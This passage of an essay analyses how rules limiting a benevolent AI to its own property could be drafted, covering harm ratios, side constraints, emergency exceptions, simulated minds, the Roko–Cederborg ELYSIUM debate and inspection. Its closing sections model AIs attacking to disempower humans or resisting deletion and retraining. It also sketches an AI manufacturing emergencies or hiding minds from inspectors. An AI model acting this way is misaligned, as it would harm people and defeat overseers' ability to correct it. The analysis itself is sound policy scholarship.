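| Act | Total benefit | Total harm | Score at ratio 1 | Score at ratio 4 | Score at ratio 10 |
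|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 1 unit to give someone 3 | 3 | 1 | +2 | −1 | −7 |
| Rescue the woman, with a million flickers | 100 | 20 | +80 | +20 | −100 |
| Kill one villager to save six | 600 | 100 | +500 | +200 | −400 |

Every ratio that allows the rescue also allows the killing, because the formula adds up harms without regard to how many people share them. Most of us think it matters a great deal whether a million people each lose a moment of light or one person is killed.

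The AI could ignore harms below some minimum size. Freeman's whole-number scale might do this by accident, because a loss of 0.00002 is far smaller than one step (unless the AI treated it as one chance in 50,000 of losing a whole step). But ignored harms add up, as they did on the river, and after 50,000 losses of this size everybody would have lost a full unit.

### What counts as harm

Freeman's messages leave open what the AI should compare a person's situation with when it decides whether it has harmed them. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare it with how the person would have fared if the AI had taken some default action instead. They then subtract extra for harm:

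$$V = U - \lambda h$$

Here $U$ is the person's utility, $h$ is the harm and $\lambda$ is the AI's harm aversion. Harm already lowers $U$ by $h$, so the AI counts harm $1 + \lambda$ times as heavily as benefit. Freeman's ratio of 10 is therefore equivalent to $\lambda = 9$, although Freeman weighs harm against benefit across people, while Richens and colleagues do so across one person's possible futures.

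Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment B cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way, 80% survive. But A kills nobody, while half of the patients B kills, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. At a ratio of 1, both treatments score 0.3. At a ratio of 10, A still scores 0.3, while B scores $0.4 - 10 \times 0.1 = -0.6$.

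Giving weight to harm can greatly reduce it with little loss of benefit. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90% and reduced the benefit by only 2%. The same might be true of the AI's irrigation if the last few litres it pumps add little to its own crop and do most of the damage downstream.

The drafter still has to choose the default against which harm is measured. If the AI cuts off the piped water that the village has come to depend on, it harms everyone compared with a default of continued supply, but perhaps nobody compared with one in which the village never had piped water. It would also help to know how much harm the AI itself expects to do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses the same kind of comparison and suggests that outsiders could infer the expected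 harm approximately from data on the AI's behaviour.

### Rules that no benefit can outweigh

A side constraint leaves the AI's score alone and removes actions from its list. If $A_C$ is the set of actions that comply with the constraint, the AI picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A_C} \; \mathbb{E}[\,U(w) \mid a\,]$$

and no benefit, however large, can put a forbidden action back into $A_C$. This blocks the organ theft even if it would save a thousand people. It allows the rescue from the lift as long as the power is the AI's to divert.

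Nozick's version of the constraint is very strict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that you may not kill one innocent person even if that is the only way to stop someone else from murdering three. The constraint forbids you to murder, rather than requiring you to minimise the number of murders. An AI that aimed to minimise trespasses would have a reason to break into a burglar's house and take his tools. A property limit that works as a side constraint would forbid this.

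Nozick argued that people lead separate lives, so a gain to one person doesn't make up for a loss imposed on another. Critics reply that even if separateness is a reason against sacrificing one person for others, it could be a strong reason without being an absolute one. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) accuses him of an illicit slide from "to some extent" to "entirely". Nozick left open whether rights must give way to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror".

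*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a rule-following AI that treats causing harm as worse than allowing it, but makes exceptions for catastrophes above a certain threshold. A person might face a case that qualifies once in a lifetime, if ever. An AI that helps run power grids and hospitals for a billion people might face one every week, so its threshold would have to be much higher than a person's.

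A strict rule doesn't have to make an AI unhelpful. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated rescue vehicle. Its user has told it to fetch a man called John before a deadline, and a norm prohibits entering hazard zones. An agent that only maximises its rescue score detours through a hazard to pick up Sheila and reaches John too late. An agent that also follows the norm makes the detour safely but still misses John's deadline. An agent that follows the norm and keeps its commitments goes round the hazards to John, then collects a third person, Max. However, hazard zones in this simulation slow the vehicle down, so obeying the rule often saves time, whereas keeping off a neighbour's land usually doesn't.

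*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) develops a method for training a utility-maximising agent under ethical and social norms, such as respect for private spaces. But *Bounded Morality* (2026) points out that the set of permitted actions typically shrinks as an agent considers more people and a longer future, and in extreme cases no action is permitted. If the AI's own dam is about to fail, for example, draining it may flood one villager's field and leaving it may flood another's. The drafter needs a rule for choosing between violations, even if the rule is only to do the least damage and compensate the owner.

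### Small risks

A tractor on a public road has a small chance of hitting somebody's wall. If the AI may not take any risk of damaging other people's property, it can't drive a tractor to market. Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm is enough to violate someone's rights, according to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, and his question still has no agreed answer. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, says we may impose some risks on a person without her consent and others only with it, and that we sometimes owe her compensation if the harm happens. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, thinks the puzzles about risk come from using one idea of risk where we need two, which are roughly how probable a harm is and how normal it would be.

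*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) gives the most usable answer for a drafter. Negative rights are rights against interference, such as the rights to life and property. In the paper's scheme, an AI would predict whether a court-like body would judge that a plan violates such a right. It would drop any plan whose risk of violation was above a threshold, set extremely low but not at zero, and would count smaller risks against a plan. The paper notes that people already accept risks from other machines. In the United States, about one person dies on the roads each year for every 7,400 vehicles.

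They also want to make sure that success at the AI's main task can never outweigh a serious risk to rights. One way is to cap the reward for the task. Suppose the most the AI can earn is $R_{\max}$, a violation costs it $P$, and a plan has probability $q$ of causing one. The plan's expected score is at most

$$R_{\max} - qP$$

which is positive only if $q$ is less than $R_{\max}/P$. If the drafter will tolerate a risk of 1 in 10,000, then $P$ should be 10,000 times $R_{\max}$. Bajgar and Horenovsky write the penalty as $R_{\max}/p$ but describe $p$ as the probability with which the AI should respect the right, which can't be what they need. With $p = 0.9999$, the penalty would barely exceed the reward, and the AI could accept a violation that was almost certain. The formula works if $p$ is the tolerated probability of a violation.

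A cap deals with the worry that a more powerful AI will always find more good to weigh against a villager's rights, but it also makes the AI undervalue larger benefits. To adapt an example from Bajgar and Horenovsky, suppose that saving 100 lives earns 90 points and saving 1,000 lives earns 99. The AI would prefer a 50% chance of saving 100 people (45 points) to a 25% chance of saving 1,000 (about 25 points), although the second gamble saves five times as many people on average. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that a cap may not suit every task, and it seems to suit "do as much good as you can" badly.

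A threshold for each action isn't enough either. If the AI takes a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, it has about a 63% chance of committing at least one every day. So the drafter should limit the total risk over a period. In *The Paralysis Argument* (2019), the philosophers William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen describe another failure. You are about to press a button whose chance of killing one person is just low enough to ignore, and then learn that it would kill a million people with the same probability. You should clearly think again. Bajgar and Horenovsky's scheme can handle this case because the penalty rises with the severity of the violation.

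The paralysis argument itself is a more serious threat to any rule that weighs harm above benefit. Driving to the shops slightly delays other people, which can change when they conceive and therefore which children exist. Some of those children will cause fatal accidents, and others will prevent them. Suppose a trip to the shops leads to $n$ deaths and saves $n$ lives in ways nobody could foresee. If harm and benefit count equally, these cancel out. If harm counts $r$ times as much, they add up to $-(r-1)n$, or $-9n$ at Freeman's ratio of 10, which outweighs the benefit of the groceries. It seems to follow that the AI should do as little as possible.

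One reply is that the trip to market is as likely to help any particular person as to harm them. MacAskill and Mogensen don't find this convincing, but a drafter could still adopt it by having the AI work out each person's overall prospects before applying the ratio. The trip would then score zero for its distant effects, but the two medical treatments would become equal again, because both improve a patient's chance of survival by the same amount. MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to avoid paralysis by accepting a very demanding duty to improve the long-run future. This duty would turn the AI back into the global optimiser that the limit was meant to rule out.

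A limit on means largely avoids the problem, since an accident in 2090 isn't a trespass by the AI's tractor. A limit on effects needs a rule for which distant harms count. If the rule excluded every harm that passes through other people's choices, the AI could sell weapons to a dictator, one of MacAskill and Mogensen's examples. It seems better to exclude only harms that the AI can't connect to its action by any particular route.

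### The sluice gate

The AI's gauges show that the river will flood the village in three hours. The only sluice gate that could divert the water is on land belonging to a man who is at sea and can't answer his phone. The AI has a tractor at his fence, but opening the gate would ruin his hay.

Under a strict limit, the AI couldn't drive the tractor across the meadow to open the gate, even to save the village. Most of us would think very badly of a person who let a village drown to avoid stepping into a meadow, and this is probably the strongest objection to an absolute rule. Bajgar and Horenovsky's scheme doesn't require a rescue, because they see no reason to oblige every AI to help people. But a benevolent AI would want to open the gate without being obliged to, so the only question is whether the limit should allow it.

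Someone could defend the strict limit by arguing that exceptions are dangerous when the agent is very clever. If there are no exceptions, a camera at the fence can show whether the AI obeyed. An exception for emergencies would require somebody to check the AI's claim that there was one, and the AI may have the only gauges. I doubt this defence would satisfy the villagers.

The cost of the strict rule falls on them, and the benefit is protection against an abuse that may never happen.

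An emergency exception would let the AI open the gate and pay for the hay afterwards. American law broadly applies the same rule to people who use someone else's property to escape a sudden danger. Nozick defended something similar in one chapter, allowing some boundary crossings without consent if the person who crosses pays full compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this fits badly with his claim that people are inviolable and doesn't protect them against paternalism. If compensation only has to cover a person's net loss, an AI that secretly improves the villagers' ploughing owes them nothing, because they come out ahead. A general rule of "cross and pay" would therefore permit almost everything a competent benevolent AI wanted to do.

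So the exception has to depend on the emergency, not just on payment. In *Southwark London Borough Council v Williams*, an English case from 1971, homeless families had moved into empty council houses and pleaded necessity. The Court of Appeal rejected the defence because their plight was "an obstinate and longstanding state of affairs" rather than an immediate danger. Lord Denning warned that necessity "would open a door no man could shut". On this test the flood is an emergency, but smoking and soil erosion are not.

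Even this test might not constrain a powerful AI. It might calculate the last day on which a smoker could quit and still avoid cancer, and call that day an emergency. Or it might notice a weak embankment in May, say nothing, and have a real emergency by October. The drafter could limit the exception to dangers that threaten life within hours, and exclude any that the AI caused or could have warned the owner about in time.

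Presumed consent instead lets the AI in when the owner would say yes if it could ask him. If he has often said that he would rather lose the village than his hay, presumed consent would keep the AI out, though an emergency exception might still let it in. Presumed consent works well enough for most owners, and it respects their wishes better than compensation alone. But an AI that predicts people well could presume their consent to nearly anything, and would have less reason to ask. Even if its predictions were right 95% of the time, 10,000 presumed consents a year would include about 500 intrusions that the owners would have refused. Nozick joked about the social contract that "tacit consent isn't worth the paper it's not written on". A drafter could reasonably apply the joke here and accept presumed consent only when the owner is out of reach and people would die if the AI waited.

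The AI could also be limited to warning people and offering help. It would ring every house, call the fire brigade, send its own lorries to carry people out, and tell the officials where the gate is. With three hours to spare, this might save everyone, and a fire officer with legal authority could open the gate, but with only ten minutes it would probably fail. The AI's influence can also grow under this rule. If it tells a frightened villager exactly which fence to climb and which lever to pull, it has effectively opened the gate itself. After enough accurate warnings, people may do whatever it says. The drafter could require the AI to send its warnings to public officials as well, and to tell people who owns the land they would be entering.

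Bajgar and Horenovsky offer a way to keep exceptions from multiplying. They accept that most rights can give way to other rights or to the public interest, but they want exceptions to be either clearly defined in advance or decided by a legitimate public authority. The AI wouldn't be allowed to make up its own exception during an emergency such as a flood. If it was unsure whether an exception applied, it would ask a human or choose an action that was clearly permitted.

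A far-sighted AI should rarely need the exception. It can see from the maps that the village depends on one gate, write to the owner in the dry season, offer to pay for any lost hay, and ask permission to open the gate in a flood. If he agrees, the AI has his actual consent. If he refuses, the village has several months to build another gate.

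## What the AI may not do on its own property

Rules about fields, rivers and sluice gates don't limit what the AI does inside its own data centre. Suppose it prepares for the next flood by simulating a night-time flood in the village 10,000 times, in enough detail that the 200 simulated villagers in each run think and feel much as the real ones do. The AI has used only its own property, and the real village gets an excellent evacuation plan. But if the simulated villagers can suffer, the AI has put two million of them through a flood.

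Those villagers would be moral patients, meaning beings whose treatment matters for their own sake. A benevolent AI would give their fear some weight but might still decide that the plan was worth it. A property limit that protects only outsiders wouldn't stop the AI from going ahead.

### Somebody else's boundary inside the house

Liberal societies already restrict what owners do in private, and neither ownership nor sovereignty makes serious harm to others a private matter. Carlsmith gives the examples of a parent who tortures a child in the living room with the blinds drawn, a government that commits atrocities inside its own borders, and, perhaps before long, somebody who makes digital minds suffer on a home computer.

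He observes that when outsiders may step in, it is often because someone inside the boundary has violated another person's boundary. The parent has violated the child's own body, so her rescuer is acting on more than a meddling preference about how the parent lives. In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, humans decide to use force against aliens who eat their own conscious children, but they also look for ways to save the children while preserving the aliens' culture.

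Carlsmith's observation gives a drafter a fairly good test, asking whether anyone inside the property is having their own boundary violated. It works well for children, tenants and farmhands. Applying it to the simulated villagers requires first deciding whether they are moral patients. The hens on the AI's farm can plainly suffer, but the law counts them as property, so a rule that people are never property doesn't protect them. The test fails for a mind that suffers without anyone doing anything to it.

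### A cruelty that breaks no rule

The fullest dispute on the subject is about that last case. In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) suggests giving every person an AI called an Advocate, which works out what that person would want on reflection and builds a private utopia to match. (The name stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind".) The utopias don't overlap, so someone who wants a volcano lair can have one without taking a volcano from anyone else. People who want to live together can pool their resources.

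A few baseline rules apply everywhere. An Advocate may create new minds only if those minds enthusiastically consent to being created. Nobody may inflict unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it, and nobody may use a utopia as a weapon. This arrangement is close to a property limit with one AI per owner.

Thomas Cederborg, who studies what would happen if developers built the AI they were aiming for, replied with a counterexample. He assumed that every Advocate represents its person perfectly and that enforcement never fails.

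Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone and would prefer a world without heretics or suffering. But he cares that an ethical AI built his utopia, and he believes an ethical AI must punish any heretics. He ranks this duty above avoiding suffering. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's Advocate sets out to punish him.

The Advocate can't touch Steve, so it designs OldSteve, the person Steve would have become in certain circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a moral obligation to exist, and he consents enthusiastically. Nobody tortures him, but he suffers horribly, entirely because of how his own mind works. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself and finds his suffering horrific. The Advocate can make many slightly varied copies of OldSteve and keep them alive for a very long time.

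The example is contrived, but it illustrates a weakness in Roko's rules. They prohibit particular ways of wronging a mind, and a clever agent with a reason to do harm will look for one that isn't on the list. The example also has two victims. Cederborg presents it as an attack on Steve, but OldSteve is the one in agony, and his agony would matter just as much if Steve had never lived. The rules have to protect both of them, which may take more than one rule.

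### Roko's repairs

Roko first answered that this would be a problem only if the Advocates were much more powerful than the AIs that check for aggression. Cederborg pointed out that he had already assumed perfect enforcement, which doesn't help if the rules permit the act.

Roko then said that the published rules were only a sketch, and that an AI-assisted negotiation could settle the full set when people set ELYSIUM up. The difficulty is the negotiation's starting point. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* examines a later version of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which delegates bargain as though a random draw among their votes would decide the outcome. If one of 100 delegates wants to do 1,000 units of harm to each of the others, his vote has a 1% chance of winning, so each of them expects to lose 10 units and would concede up to 10 to stop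 him. If he wants to do 10,000 units of harm to each, they would each concede up to 100. Delegates who want to do more harm therefore get more in the negotiation, which Cederborg says went unnoticed for a long time.

Roko's more interesting suggestion relies on distance, since most human conflicts arise between people who live close together and very few people pursue a vendetta across an ocean. He proposed a "cosmic block" that would let Steve prevent other utopias from knowing about him, apart from a few agreed checks such as whether torture is going on. Bob's Advocate couldn't plan against Steve if it didn't know he existed.

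Cederborg doubted that the block would work. Bob's morality condemns any heretic who may exist, so forgetting Steve doesn't remove the Advocate's reason to look for one. The Advocate might find traces of Steve in negotiations over who wants to live with whom, or in the people he had influenced. Erasing those traces would mean deleting everyone's memories of Steve and of every conversation about him. The checks wouldn't detect OldSteve either, because nobody is torturing him. Roko conceded part of this, suggesting that Bob's Advocate might create "OldEve", based on somebody whose personality is close but not identical to Steve's, because the desire to harm people like her is really the same as the desire to harm people like Steve.

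He also proposed letting people pay to stop a computation. If somebody spends an amount $R$ on running one, anyone else can give up $R$ to prevent it, and both amounts are destroyed. Since both sides lose, they have a reason to negotiate, and nobody needs to attack the whole system to stop one computation inside it.

Cederborg answered that ten people could use this to kill nine. Suppose all nineteen start with 1 unit each. The ten surrender 9 units in total, which stops everything the nine are running, including the nine themselves. Each of the ten has 0.1 units left, which may be enough if they only want a long and simple life. The ten could also threaten people one at a time with the same treatment unless those people changed how they lived, and the threats would work until nine people had refused. On a larger scale, 55% of the population could surrender 45% of all resources to wipe out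 everything the other 45% owned, and have 10% left.

Roko replied that the system should forbid threats, as states forbid protection rackets, and that a majority this hostile would have stopped anyone from building ELYSIUM. But Cederborg's ten would be content to carry out their threat, so if they couldn't make it, they might do what they would have threatened. And the people in Cederborg's majority have Advocates that have worked out what they want and coordinated them, while the people who would have to block the project beforehand would not have that help.

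Cederborg seems clearly right about the payment scheme. It allows people to do something prohibited if they pay for it, and people with few needs can pay more easily than people with many. It also doesn't help the minds that most need protection, such as OldSteve, who owns nothing he could surrender.

### Limiting what an AI may want for other people

Adding a rule against minds like OldSteve would close this gap, but the Advocate would look for the next one. Cederborg compares this to keeping a clever AI in a box. If the AI wants to get out, sealing every hole a human can find isn't enough, so it is better to build an AI that doesn't want to leave. In *A necessary Membrane formalism feature*, he reaches the same conclusion about the boundaries researchers hope to draw around people. To protect Steve reliably, the boundary has to include the point at which an AI adopts preferences about him.

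His alternative therefore gives each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them an AI adopts. He sketched one version in a comment on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. The AI would count a preference about a person only if the preference amounted to concern for that person's well-being, or if that person would approve of the AI counting it.

Cederborg illustrates the difference with Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles. Everybody else wants Dave to become someone who doesn't like it, and an AI could change him without side effects. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave. An AI that gave him influence over preferences about himself would leave him alone. Applied to the village, the rule might sort people's wishes like this:

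| What somebody wants | Does the AI count it? |
|---|---|
| Bob wants Steve punished for heresy | No |
| Steve's sister wants him to see a doctor | Yes, as concern for him |
| Everybody wants Dave to stop liking to crack his knuckles | No, unless Dave approves |
| A neighbour wants a smoker's cigarettes to disappear, for the sake of her lungs | Yes, as concern for her |
| Bob wants all heretics punished and has never heard of Steve | Unclear |

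Roko objected that letting everybody influence the preferences of a single AI would cause far more conflict than giving them separate places. Cederborg thinks that this kind of influence avoids contradictions, because people control what the AI wants for them and not what happens in the world. He accepts that if Steve cares deeply about how an AI treats a historical monument, the AI may still treat it in a way he hates, without any wish to hurt him. Cederborg calls his condition necessary but far from sufficient for safety, and he admits that many cases will be unclear. The last row of the table is serious because most persecution starts by targeting a category of people and only later identifies individuals.

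Some people would also reject the condition on principle. Cederborg imagines a man named Gregg, who sincerely believes that any AI must hurt heretics as much as possible. If two people like Gregg each regard the other as a heretic, no arrangement can satisfy both. Nathan Helm-Burger, who commented on the membrane post, concluded that trying to satisfy everyone's preferences makes no sense, and preferred the loosest world government that could prevent catastrophe. Such a government would protect people from Gregg without his agreement.

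The fourth row matters most for a benevolent AI. Cederborg's rule excludes spite but allows paternalism, because the wish to take away the smoker's cigarettes is a form of concern for her. A property limit stops the AI from taking her cigarettes whatever the motive, but it doesn't stop the AI from acting on somebody's hatred inside its own data centre. The two rules therefore complement each other quite well, especially if the AI builds its idea of the good from what people want, since some of the villagers may want their neighbours to suffer.

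Neither rule stops the flood simulation, though. The AI bears the simulated villagers no ill will and is using only its own servers.

### Communities that people can leave

Nozick proposed a simpler safeguard for people who live under someone else's idea of a good life, the right to leave. The last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* describes a framework in which people form whatever communities they like, communist or monastic for example, and nobody may impose a utopia on others. According to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the state's job in this framework is to stop communities from attacking one another and to protect each member's right to leave.

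Nozick doubted that one pattern could suit everybody. He also thought that even if an ideal pattern existed, it was enormously unlikely that anyone could design it in advance, according to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023). This is an argument against global optimisation as well as central planning. A very capable AI might design better than any human planner, but when people are free to leave a community, whether they stay or go is still evidence about it that doesn't depend on the designer's judgement.

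The right of exit would let a property-limited AI try ambitious things on its own land. It could found a town there with strict rules about diet, debt and tobacco, and invite anyone who wanted to live that way. A smoker who wants to quit might gladly move there. The same rules would be tyranny if the AI imposed them on the village, but they are much less worrying in a town that residents can easily leave on an hourly bus to the village.

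In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) re-examines Nozick's framework in light of very advanced AI. He argues that a right to leave requires a right to enter somewhere else and some way to found new communities. Existing states own the vast majority of land and restrict who may settle on it, so he thinks the present world is closer to the bad version of the framework than to the good one. If a single AI owned nine tenths of everything, people who left one of its towns would probably arrive in another, so the right to leave depends on the cap on what AIs may own.

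Ramsahoye's worst case of this kind is a world of sealed communities that nobody can leave and no outside idea can reach. Communities might seal themselves off in self-defense. A community that filters news and closes its borders to keep out an aggressive culture also traps its members and hides the alternatives from them, but if it opens up to free them, the aggressive culture may take over. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of the paper, calls this the symmetry problem. Whether a community can keep the aggressive culture out and still let its members leave is an open question.

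An AI that runs a town has less excuse for closing it to outside information, because a property limit already forbids the AI to spread its rules by force. A drafter could still let it keep out tobacco advertisements, as long as it never blocks bus timetables, letters from relatives, or news of how people live elsewhere.

### Minds that grow up inside, and minds made to stay

The freedom to leave gives the least protection to people who never chose to enter. A child born in the AI's town may not know that other places exist, or may have learnt nothing that would help her live in one. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* notes that Nozick saw this problem and wrote that children must somehow learn about the range of alternatives, but left the details unresolved.

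Roko cites one answer from Scott Alexander's essay on an imaginary archipelago of communities. A central government there enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a representative to teach every child about the other islands and how to ask to leave. This is sensible, but it requires a government that can enter every community and overrule parents. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas denies Nozick's claim that the framework is equivalent to a minimal state, and the need to protect children gives some reason to agree with him.

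An AI can make the problem far worse by designing the members, because a right to leave protects only those who might want to leave. Ramsahoye warns that a state could manufacture people whose values suit it, so that nobody inside ever wants to go. OldSteve is an example of such a mind, since he thinks he has a duty to exist.

A drafter also can't rely on the usual reasons why nobody owns the people they bring into existence. *A Critique of Nozick's Comments on Parental Obligations and Children's Rights* (Desyllas, 2025) credits Nozick with seeing that those who cause a child to exist have obligations to it. Nozick had also noticed that if people own what they make with their labour, as Locke's theory holds, parents might seem to own their children. Locke's answer was that parents don't really make a child, because they don't know how to design one. This answer would fail for an AI that designed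 a mind part by part, because the AI would know how. The better reason is that something about a person, whatever its origin, rules out owning it.

Roko discusses a milder case than OldSteve's. A lonely man fills his volcano lair with companions who exist only to please him. They consent and may be fairly happy, but their lives are much narrower than they could have been. Roko admits he sees no neat boundary between this and real abuse. He suggests informed consent, backed by a test of how much of a mind's existence is miserable. He hesitates to ban such minds altogether, because a ban would deprive them of lives they would have enjoyed.

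Some philosophers think that preventing happy people from coming into existence counts against a ban on creating minds. But if a mind is never created, nobody misses out, whereas a mind created badly has to live with the result. When an AI could create millions of minds in an afternoon, it seems right to be much more cautious about creating them than about letting existing people live as they choose.

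### Four prohibitions and an inspector

A property limit therefore needs some rules for what the AI does on its own property. The most important forbids the AI from causing severe suffering to any being that may well be a moral patient, even for a good purpose and even if the being consented in advance. This should be a side constraint, because a benevolent AI will usually have a good purpose. A vet on the AI's farm may still hurt a cow while treating it, since the treatment is for the cow's own benefit. The rule would forbid the detailed flood simulation, but the AI could probably get most of the same plan from a crude model in which the villagers are dots that move uphill.

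The AI should also need a public licence before it creates any mind that might be able to suffer. The licence could require that the mind's life be worth living by some independent test, and forbid the AI from designing the mind to consent or to want to stay. It could require the AI to set aside enough money for the mind to run somewhere else if it left. That requirement extends Yudkowsky's old rule that anyone who creates a person must provide for them, and it would make creating a million minds very expensive.

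A third rule would forbid the AI to keep anyone from leaving, whether by locking the gate or by hiding the alternatives. A fourth would forbid it to use its property to hurt a particular person or group outside, by any method. Cederborg's condition belongs under this fourth rule, because a ban on known methods would miss the next OldSteve, but an AI that gave no weight to Bob's hatred would have no reason to invent one.

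Enforcing all four rules requires somebody to inspect the AI's property. The AI can't inspect itself, and a copy of it would share its mistakes. The villagers shouldn't do it alone either, since some of them may be competitors or hold a grudge. Public inspectors are the obvious choice, with technical help from people and systems that the AI neither pays nor trains. They could have wider powers than the police, who need grounds for suspicion to search a villager's house, because the law can make routine inspection a condition of the AI's owning a data centre. The AI's tenants and farmhands should keep the ordinary protection of privacy in their rooms.

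The licence will be easier to enforce than the ban on suffering. There is no agreed test for whether a program is in pain, but an inspector with full access can at least ask what each large computation is for and whether it is licensed. A mind could still be hidden inside something that looks like a weather model, so the AI should have to keep its large computations in a form that outsiders can read.

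If a community or a state abuses its members and refuses inspection, outsiders may have to intervene. Ramsahoye would accept targeted, non-violent action against regimes that use the principle of non-interference to trap people. Public authorities, rather than the AI, should make that decision. If the AI hears a child screaming in a house beside its field, it should call the police at once and tell them everything it knows. It may go in only under the emergency exception, which requires that the child's life is in danger and nobody else can reach her in time.

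## What would make a powerful AI keep to the limit

The rules proposed so far work only if the AI cooperates or somebody is strong enough to enforce them without its cooperation. For example, an inspector can search the data centre only if the AI lets them in, and enforcing a cap on what the AI owns requires somebody who can find all its accounts.

A powerful AI might keep to the limit because it values the limit for its own sake, in which case it would leave the villagers' cigarettes alone even if nobody could ever find out. It might also keep to the limit because it gets more of what it wants by trading with the village than by overriding it, or because other people and machines could stop it. Much of the writing on AI and property is about whether trading would serve the AI better, and it usually assumes an AI that doesn't care about people at all. A limit that holds for that AI may not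 hold for a benevolent one, which can be tempted to override people for their own good.

### Neighbours who obey the law

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) describes asking his students what sort of robots they would like to live with. Most wanted robots that were weak, short-lived and low in status. At a workshop soon afterwards, two dozen experts were happy with powerful robots but mostly agreed that it was very important for the robots to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point. Someone who had to move to another country would look for people to trade with and a place where theft was rare, rather than choose by how its people answered a survey about values.

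Hanson wrote that once robots are vastly more capable than people, the choice is more like choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she mostly needs neighbours who are law-abiding enough to respect her property. In a very rich economy, even modest savings would buy her a comfortable life. Hanson's condition is that the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with us. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* applies the idea to uploads, which are human minds running on computers, and recommends letting them lend and sell to one another through the same institutions they use with everyone else.

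One reader asked why, if we can build robots that value obeying the law, we wouldn't give them other good values too. The AI in this case has both. A more serious problem is why the robots would keep obeying. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* raises the worry that, at first glance, a creature with the power to take people's property would do so whenever the property, minus the cost of stealing it, was worth more than anything its owners might produce with it. Retirees today are protected partly by people who expect to retire themselves.

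### Why each side might attack first

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AIs roughly as capable as humans, so that either side might lose a fight. They treat humans and AIs as two players. Each can attack, meaning try to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
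| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking back and nothing by not attacking. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and any payoffs in the same order would give the same result.

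Humans could start the fight for reasons other than fear of the AI. A company that owns an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40% would prefer one with 80% overlap, so it has a reason to delete or retrain the one it has. The law lets it do so, and the police would help if the AI resisted. This applies to a benevolent AI too, because a company that wanted profits could delete it for caring too much about the village.

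Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein also consider a legal right not to be deleted. Suppose this right moves 1,500 points from humans to an AI that obeys while humans exploit it. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But this peace is fragile, because no transfer would work if exploiting an obedient AI were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000. Giving the AI the 1,000 it needs would then leave humans with less than 3,000.

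### How trade could keep the peace

Their solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AIs couldn't usefully sign a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But they could sign smaller contracts that a court could enforce against either side, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. The AI also needs property rights, so that people can't confiscate what it earns, and the right to sue for damage, so that they can't open every negotiation by threatening to destroy the AI.

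In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking, and there are still more trades to come.

This result depends on how much the two sides care about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that adding it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but more trades aren't always enough. Suppose each side values gains 5% less for every year it has to wait. Trading once a day forever is then worth about 21,000, but trading once a week forever is worth only about 3,000, so adding more weeks can't bring the total to 5,000. The trades therefore have to be frequent or large.

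Trade doesn't remove the danger of a first strike either. An AI that keeps trading while humans attack still gets nothing, whereas fighting back gets it 1,000. With the rights, attacking is no longer always the better choice, but trading is better only for a side that expects the other to trade. Something other than the rights has to create that trust.

The humans also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to overtake people at every task eventually, but think people could still find work through comparative advantage. Their example is an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than any human, but would rather spend the computing time on primes, so it hires people to do the maintenance and gives them vaccine formulas in return. This works if the AI is short of computer chips, because people don't need chips to live. If it is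 short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to let them starve.

The model is an argument against the most cautious form of ownership, in which the AI owns nothing and acts only on delegated authority. Such an AI has little to lose by breaking the rules. A strict cap on its wealth has a similar effect, because an AI at the cap gains less from further trade. The drafter therefore has to choose between giving the AI a stake in the system and making sure it can't buy the village. The choice is somewhat easier if the AI is benevolent, because it would still gain from earning money that it had to give away.

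### Fear of being next

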